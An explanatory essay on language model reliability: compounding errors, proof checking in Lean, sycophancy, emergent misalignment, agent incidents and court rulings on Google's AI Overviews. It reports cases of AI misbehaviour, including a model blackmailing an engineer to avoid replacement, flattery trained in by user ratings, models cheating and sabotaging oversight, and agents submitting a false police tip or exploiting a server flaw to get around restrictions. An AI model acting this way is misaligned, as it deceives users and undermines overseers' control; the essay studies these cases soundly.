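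They reasoned that if the opening of a trace predicts failure better than the whole trace does, the model probably settled on a wrong approach early and followed it with confidence, which they call committed failure. If the whole trace predicts failure best, the model probably stayed unsure throughout, which they call persistent uncertainty. Across 23 combinations of model and test, they classed 14 as committed and nine as persistent, and reported that their predictions held in 20.

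Those numbers are weak evidence that a trace reveals which kind of failure has occurred, although the idea of two kinds is plausible. All 14 committed failures were bound to show a better prediction from an opening, because the definition of committed failure required it. In most of them the advantage was small enough to be due to chance, and the average was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the researchers' own tests, comparing repeated answers predicted errors better than measuring the uncertainty in a single trace. Three models answered a set of graduate-level science questions 15 times each. Agreement among the answers scored about 0.78, while single-trace uncertainty scored about 0.42. Combining the two was slightly better than agreement alone, though the gain for each model could again be due to chance.

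### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

This arithmetic is relevant to another well-known study from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), which gave models puzzles that could be made larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero, and on the hardest puzzles they wrote shorter traces. Many readers took this as proof that the models could not really reason.

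But even a model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi without an error only about 36% of the time. Alex Lawsen replied that some solutions were too long for the models' output limits, that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles were unsolvable, and that models could write a short program to produce the Hanoi moves. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*, a Spanish team argued that the models had learned to stop when they were stuck. The article also reports that an OpenAI model gave "no answer" to the hardest problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Stopping is much more useful than inventing moves, provided that the model says it has stopped.

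Real tasks also differ from the formula because a model can correct its mistakes. If it makes an error on 1% of steps and catches nine out of ten errors in time, 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. But if half of its errors come from a misconception that also affects its checking, it catches none of those and nine-tenths of the rest. Then 0.55% of steps end in a lasting error, and the chance of completing all 100 falls to about 58%. Asking the same model to check its work therefore helps less than its average accuracy suggests.

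Errors can also be concentrated in certain tasks. A model that makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten, but gets one step in ten wrong on the remaining task, still averages 99% accuracy per step. It completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly. But it almost never completes the other 10%, even with repeated attempts.

In long tasks, one mistake often leads to more. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model with its reasoning mode switched off, a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy the code in capitals and add the numbers. Its own previous lines stayed in the input. Over 20 runs (8,000 steps), the model never got the count wrong.

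Serval then inserted irrelevant text before each record, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The chance of a first error was only about 0.7% per step, but the model usually continued from the wrong number, so 63% of all lines had a wrong count.

In another experiment, Serval planted a mistake by adding 10 to the count partway through. The model carried the mistake forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later record, the model recovered within two steps every time. Keeping a reliable record outside the conversation was very effective for this model, though larger models may need it less. Earlier work that Serval cites found that switching on a model's reasoning mode stopped past errors from causing new ones.

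The formula also assumes that every step is equally hard. Qwen3-8B had to flag any code it had seen before, and its error rate on this part of the task rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It had more codes to remember by then, and some of the repeated codes had first appeared 300 steps earlier. It also began to flag new codes as repeats.

In early 2025, models' success rate on practical tasks fell steeply as the tasks got longer. The research group METR timed human experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises the results, in which the best models completed nearly all tasks that take people under four minutes but fewer than 10% of those that take over four hours. The length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months.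 At that pace, this length would have grown about eightfold between March 2025 and December 2026, so the four-hour figure is badly out of date.

An external check on a model's output can greatly improve the results. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test in which models plan multi-day trips under many constraints, such as a budget. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best combination of such a model with external checking programs reached about 65%.

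Programs cannot check some kinds of work. In an experiment reported in a July 2026 preprint, leading AI agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the research questions from two unpublished papers, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The agents had to review the literature, run the experiments and write the papers. The original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The causes they listed included poor judgement of what is worth publishing, trouble backing out of dead ends and a gradual drift from the instructions. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had written the originals, but these faults are all hard to detect by checking one step at a time.

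### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical proofs became one of the greatest successes of language models in 2026, although the arithmetic above suggests they should be among the worst tasks for them. A long proof can have thousands of steps, and one bad step can ruin it. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The next day, OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle.

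In Lean, both the theorem and the proof are code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from results already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof and the model can try again, so errors cannot pile up unnoticed, however long the proof is.

The model's failure rate also matters much less, because a failed attempt does no harm. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems in early October, after its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

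Lean does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one people meant to prove. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, somebody has to read the formal statement and compare it with the original. If the translation is wrong, Lean may certify a true theorem about something else without warning.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how translating a text into Lean can hide a false premise. Suppose the text defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in whole numbers from zero upwards. The definition assumes that such a number exists, but none does, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always works. Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses this function makes *n* equal to 0, and Lean will accept further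 proofs about *n*.

They also prove that no program could decide in every case whether a definition like this one refers to anything. This limits full automation, but a person can still check a particular translation, as they did here.

Even if the formal theorem is the right one, the accompanying written proof may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), but the proof used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0. When the researchers told the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

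They found similar mismatches in a far more important proof. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five. Another estimate in the code has a different formula and argument from the one in the paper.

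Bastounis and colleagues think Lean has shown that the theorem is true. They do not say that the paper is wrong, but they think its argument needs the same scrutiny as any other. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mismatches between the written and formal proofs are to be expected if a model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, since nothing in that process rewards it for staying close to the written proof. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker that helps people compare the two versions by reporting where the formal proof relies on a term's definition.

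A certificate also does little to explain why a theorem is true. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Yuen makes the same complaint about another of OpenAI's proofs in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*.

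Most everyday reasoning has no checker like Lean. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can leave her flat before the lease ends. To check the answer as Lean checks a proof, a program would need the lease, the law and the facts of the case written in an exact language. Lawyers might disagree about how to translate a phrase such as "reasonable notice", and logic cannot establish whether the landlord received her letter. Parts of the answer may still be easy to check, such as the number of days between two dates. Somebody has to check the rest by reading the lease and following the argument.

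## Behaviour that developers did not expect

Developers test for false facts and faulty reasoning because they know that language models produce both. Models also do things that no test covered. A behaviour is unexpected if the developer's tests gave no reason to predict it, so it stops being unexpected once the developer starts measuring it.

Suppose a clinic has a chatbot that books appointments. A patient mentions that her tablets make her feel low, and the chatbot congratulates her on deciding to stop taking them. This reply is unexpected if the tests included no patients in low spirits. Unexpected behaviour differs from ordinary variation, known errors and deliberate misuse. A patient who asks twice when the clinic opens may be told "at nine" and then "9 a.m. on weekdays", because sampling produces such differences, and rewording the question can too. If the chatbot books the wrong day,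 and tests had shown that it does so in 2% of bookings, the mistake is part of a known error rate. If a prankster writes a prompt that gets it to insult the doctors, that is deliberate misuse.

Deliberate misuse can also lead to behaviour that developers did not expect. In February 2024, Reddit users spread a prompt meant to provoke Microsoft's Copilot, which addressed it as "SupremacyAGI" and complained about having to worship it. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, Copilot often accepted the role, and it threatened one user with torture and death, though the prompt had not asked for threats. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and blocked it within days.

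Tests can miss rare behaviour even when they cover the right subject. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). In spring 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one conversation a week, the behaviour would occur about 50,000 times a week.

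### Many voices in one model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by novelists, scientists, salesmen, bullies and conspiracy theorists. A base model, which has had only this training, has no default personality. The website Understanding AI gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the first 143 words of an article by one of its writers, and the model identified him, although the article was newer than the model. If someone asks a base model for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about other capitals, because lists of such questions are common online. Researchers found they could get an answer by presenting the question as part of a dialogue between a user and an assistant.

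Post-training makes the assistant the model's usual character. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a model on example conversations and then hired 40 contractors to rank its answers. Such training makes other characters less likely but doesn't remove them, and its examples cover only some of the situations that users will create. In other situations, the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from the examples, which developers can't fully predict.

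Anthropic found unexpected behaviour when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In one scenario, the model read emails hinting that a newer model would replace it. In 84% of runs, it threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible (The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*). Anthropic now believes the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer show it (Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) support this kind of explanation, because changing the pretraining text about AI changed how readily the finished models misbehaved.

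### Drift in a long conversation

In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Its replies became increasingly bizarre. It told Roose that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife.

A likely cause is that a chatbot's input includes the conversation so far. Suppose the developer's instructions take up 500 words and each exchange adds 250. After two exchanges, the instructions are half of the input, but after 50 they are less than 4%. This share is only a rough guide to their influence, since a model can give some words more weight than others. A role that has gradually emerged in the conversation also tends to persist, as the planted counting errors did in Serval's bookkeeping experiment.

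Models may also drift when no person is steering them, though one conversation can't establish this. When Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, they switched to Sanskrit after about 30 rounds, filled their messages with spiritual symbols and eventually stopped replying. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, called it "astounding, bizarre, and a little bit heartwarming".

### Rewards for approval

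On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

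OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a user proposes a bad business plan, and the model might give a frank reply or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9.

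| Weight of main signal | Weight of users' ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

With the higher weight on users' ratings, training favours the flattering reply, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either reply.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor check, because training had already rewarded the model for pleasing users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it before release. Some expert testers did report that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. OpenAI's published rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), but having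 a rule was evidently not enough to make the model follow it.

The flattery continued after OpenAI restored the old version. In May 2025, a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks told ChatGPT that scientists seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. GPT-4o called this "incredibly insightful", and the conversation continued for weeks.

Other developers' models had the same problem as OpenAI's. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they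 behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with those writers 51% of the time. When given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time on average.

The last figure leaves out replies that did not clearly endorse or reject the act. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements counted. If such a model endorsed 47% of those, it endorsed about 10% of all the statements. That is still a lot of encouragement for acts such as forgery, but much less than half.

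Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how sycophancy affects them. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model over eight rounds of live chat. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table gives the average rating after sycophantic replies minus the average after critical ones.

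| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others. Neither a friendly tone nor the label made a significant difference to these judgements. People also rated the sycophantic replies as 9–15% better and were more willing to return to the model that gave them, so training on users' preferences will tend to increase sycophancy.

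The live chat was the most realistic experiment and showed the smallest effects. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been correct to feel that they were in the right. All the participants lived in the United States, and the models tested are now old.

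### Training that spreads beyond its purpose

A developer may want a chatbot to sound kinder without changing anything else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether this works in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone and told it to keep the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral.

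After this training, the models gave wrong answers more often on all four of the researchers' tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. When the user expressed sadness along with the question, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that the Earth is flat.

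Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to expect more medical errors.

To test whether warmth was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations. The change in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, which suggests that training on these conversations was not harmful in itself. But Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment also needed models trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They made this comparison with 15,870 conversations and three other models. Average accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medical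 questions fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 points after training on warm ones.

This is a serious objection, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and they tested misconceptions and medicine by multiple choice, whereas the *Nature* study scored the models' free-form answers. In a further experiment, they trained models on material closer to the tests. Making every reply warm barely affected the results on misconceptions, but it lowered all three models' scores for honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points. Matching the tone to the subject reduced honesty less, and improved it in one model. Warmth itself probably does some harm, though some of the original effect may come from retraining models on old chat transcripts.

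Jan Betley and colleagues found a more alarming side effect in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour across many others, it is called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that insecure code presented as educational material did not have it either, so the effect seems to depend on what kind of author the code suggests.

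In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. One version of GPT-4o, further trained only to give wrong advice on car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because people are less likely to notice subtle errors in training material.

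The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the features before and after the training. One feature, which they linked to toxic characters, was active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The bad advice therefore seems to have brought out a character that the model had already learned from human text. After a model had been trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

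Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions that the training examples imply or to properties of the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still an open question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict which of its answers would go wrong afterwards.

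Replications have had mixed results. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open-weight models, mainly at the largest sizes. Realistic training may also have different effects from these artificial examples. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

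Standard tests can miss the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that trained models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The models looked normal on the usual test questions. When their instructions mentioned coding, they gave misaligned answers to the same kind of question, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. A company that retrains a model on its own data should therefore test it in settings that resemble that data, as well as on general questions.

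### When a model can act

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one was a police page with a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page did not describe a suspect.

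When Claude submitted the form, the police received a false statement that seemed to come from a witness. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. In a chat window, the same words would have been a harmless example of a tip.

The instructions contributed to this. They told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Most people would not need a rule to know that they should not invent evidence in a murder case. Before releasing Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, Anthropic assessed how it behaves when working autonomously (*System Card*, 2025), but no such assessment can cover every form on the web.

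A clear instruction did not always help either. In a separate test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. This was an ordinary error, and it mattered only because the model could submit the form itself.

Anthropic disclosed both cases in a report on 9 October 2026. The company describes most of the behaviour in the report as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a security flaw in the university's server and used the flaw to run the calculations. Training may be part of the cause, since Anthropic is removing or repairing training tasks that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools (The Tribune's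 *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*). As with the GPT-4o update, a reward appears to have encouraged behaviour it was not meant to encourage.

The false tip did little damage, because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Police found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems. They were angrier about the delay, which they called "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. Nobody was reading this test as it ran, whereas a chatbot's user would see a strange reply.

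Anthropic ended the testing process that produced the tip and added a check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built software to block such actions. The software blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic tested it on them, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

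### Whether recognition systems surprise their makers

Recognition systems can also produce unexpected outputs under the same definition. Developers could not have predicted from average accuracy that a panda would be labelled "gibbon", or that error rates would be as high for darker-skinned women as *Gender Shades* found. Phantom braking also surprised carmakers, and it involved a physical action on public roads.

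The strongest argument that voice and image recognition could also behave unexpectedly is that the cause is the same, because developers of either kind of system see only how the learned patterns behave on the inputs they test. Even emergent misalignment does not require a system that writes text. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers and are used to train chatbots. The models never scored the harmful answer higher before the experiment, but after training on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful answer was marked as better, one of them scored harmful answers higher 86% to 97% of the time across seven subjects that the training had not covered. Reward models are built from language models, however, so this result does not show that an image classifier would do the same.

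Language models can surprise their developers in a wider range of ways than recognition systems can. When a face classifier does something unexpected, the result is still a wrong label, which a tester can count. To test for what Bing told Roose, someone at Microsoft would first have had to imagine a chatbot giving a journalist advice about his marriage. The same difference applies to actions. Engineers decide in advance that detecting an obstacle can trigger a car's brakes, so they can foresee that the car might brake at the wrong moment. Haiku 4.5 had a web browser and composed its own tasks, and nobody had anticipated that it would give evidence in a murder case.

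## Why readers believe fluent answers

False answers do harm mainly when people believe them. Chatbots usually come with a warning that they can make mistakes, but many people rely on their answers without checking them. One reason is that a written answer resembles something a person has said, and people usually have good reason to believe each other.

### Reading an instrument and taking someone's word

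Suppose a father wants to know whether his daughter has a fever. If a thermometer shows 38.5 °C, he believes the number because thermometers track temperature closely and the manufacturer has tested this one. If the school nurse phones and says it is 38.5 °C, he believes her because he assumes she looked at a thermometer, can read it, and has no reason to lie. If she turns out to be wrong, he can ask her what happened.

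A talking thermometer that announces "Your temperature is 38.5 degrees" is still a measuring instrument, because only the number varies and somebody has tested whether it is right. When a chatbot answers a question about a girl's rash, it sounds like a nurse on the phone, but no nurse has looked at the rash. The chatbot composes every word of the answer, and probably nobody has tested it on that question.

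The University of Western Australia's *The unspoken rule of conversation* explains the appeal of chatbots with four principles that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. In conversation, at least in Western cultures, people expect each other to be truthful, have evidence for what they say, give as much information as the other person needs and stay relevant. Someone who answers a question with three detailed paragraphs therefore seems to have evidence for all of them.

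With human writers, fluency really is some evidence of knowledge. Suppose half of the people who write about a rare disease understand it. Of those who do, 80% write a clear and detailed account, compared with 20% of the others (the figures are invented). The chance that a clear account comes from someone who understands the disease is then

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a language model has the facts needed to answer a question. If it writes clearly 100% of the time, whether or not it has the facts, then a clear answer leaves that chance at 50%. A reader who treats clear writing as a sign of knowledge will be too confident in the model's answers, even though this rule has served her well with people.

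Other ways of judging a source also work poorly for chatbots. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveyed the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argued that chatbots present a new challenge. For example, readers can judge a newspaper's medical correspondent by their record on medicine. A chatbot writes about medicine, tax and plumbing in the same style, and a good answer on one subject is little evidence that it is reliable on the others.

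A face-match score of 0.83 is a reading rather than a statement. An operator can't interpret it without knowing the threshold and the error rates that go with it, so the score alone is unlikely to convince anyone. Problems arise when people turn the score into a statement, as the Detroit police did when they treated a possible match as an identification of Robert Williams.

A ranking program produces the order of a list of search results, but the pages listed are statements by other people. The reader can usually see who those people are, and she can also see when a hospital and an anonymous forum user disagree about a rash.

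When a language model summarizes several web pages, a hospital's advice and a forum user's guess can end up in the same confident voice. The model may also add a connection that neither source made. If the summary has links, the reader can still find the original statements, but she has to open the links.

### How well readers judge the answers

In 2026, researchers at Radboud University tested whether a chatbot's fluent style can make up for its errors. Participants who knew *The Lord of the Rings* read conversations in which the chatbot varied in fluency and accuracy. Most missed the false statements. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information.

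Accuracy may have affected the ratings even though they were equal. If fluency adds a point to a rating and errors take one off, a fluent, inaccurate chatbot and a curt, accurate one get the same rating, and readers would still prefer one that is both fluent and accurate. But readers can't lower a rating for errors they haven't noticed, so even a small bonus for fluency may have been enough to cancel the penalty for errors.

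The result is more worrying because these participants knew the subject, whereas people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. On the other hand, nothing important depended on the answers, and somebody about to take a medicine might read more carefully than these participants did.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the probabilities the models computed for those answers. They showed people the models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates were worse than the models' probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the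 answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's confidence, expressing doubt where confidence was low. People's estimates improved on both measures. Readers evidently take account of doubt when they can see it, but the usual explanations gave them too little indication of it. The remedy depends on a good measure of confidence, and post-training often makes a model's probabilities less reliable. The models in the study are also old now, and users have since had more time to learn from mistakes.

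### The Munich ruling

In May 2026, a regional court in Munich had to decide whether a written summary of search results is itself a statement and, if so, whose (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Two related publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews.

On 20 January, a search for the name of the publishers' online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. A second search six days later produced a similar text. Among other things, the overviews alleged that the company lured customers into subscriptions, billed them after phone calls that never took place, demanded money from people who had already paid, and often changed its name. They also listed the typical signs of the supposed scam and included advice for victims.

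The software had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the German publishers' and booksellers' association confirmed in an affidavit that the publishers had no connection to them.

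Google pointed to review sites where customers had complained about the publisher. The court found that these reviews were about poor service and order processing, and did not establish that anyone had unknowingly signed up for a subscription. Because the factual allegations were so damaging, Google had to prove them, and it could not. The publishers lost on two smaller points because they failed to show that an alleged link with a debt collection agency was false, and because another statement they objected to did not appear in either overview.

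Google's main defence was that it had only displayed other people's information. In Germany, a search engine is normally liable for a page in its results only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. The court refused to apply this rule to the overviews. It called them Google's own statements because they summarised and evaluated the results in new words and under new headings and, above all, contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The publishers therefore could not sue the owners of those pages, and the usual rule would have left the publishers with little protection.

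The court also thought that Google could have checked the overviews by comparing them with the linked pages. The publishers' lawyers had complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

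At the hearing, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not free a speaker from responsibility for a false statement. German courts already apply the same principle to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to look further. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

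The resulting preliminary injunction forbids Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. According to CNA's *Google to challenge German ruling*, Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, describing the errors as "specific and narrow". In *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, The Decoder expects Google to cite a Berlin ruling issued four days after the Munich one.

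In that case, a perfume company objected to overviews that named cheap imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) held that a reasonably attentive user does not expect Google to write its own content and sees the overview as a new format for search results. The Berlin court faced a different legal question, whether Google had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication, and its decision did not depend on invented facts. Still, the two courts disagree about how readers understand the same product.

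Both courts applied a legal standard of what a reasonable user would think, so neither needed an experiment. The Berlin court may well be right that users know the software is summarising other people's pages, but they can know this and still believe the summary. The experiments suggest that readers are poor at noticing when they shouldn't believe one.

*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, finds the Berlin view more realistic. It warns that providers may block too much if every generated answer counts as their own statement. Requiring them to act only after a complaint could limit this danger, and the Munich court left that option open. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) describes a Hamburg order of 29 September 2025 that took a similar approach. An AI overview had invented harsh customer criticism of a company. The court attributed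 the text to Google, but held that Google had to react only once the company gave specific proof that the claim was false.

### Whether the links support the overviews

Google's argument about checking works only if the links support the text. In Oumi's February 2026 test, about 9% of the overviews were wrong and 56% of the correct ones lacked full support. According to Oumi, an overview was fully supported only if the linked text supported every claim in it, so the 56% can include overviews with good sources for most of their claims. If an overview gave the right year for a singer's first album, with a good source, but added an unsupported detail about her childhood, it would count as correct but not fully supported.

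Of the individual claims in the overviews, 67% had support. Oumi graded only whether the answer to the question was right, so the 91% accuracy does not cover the extra details, which a reader may believe as readily as the answer.

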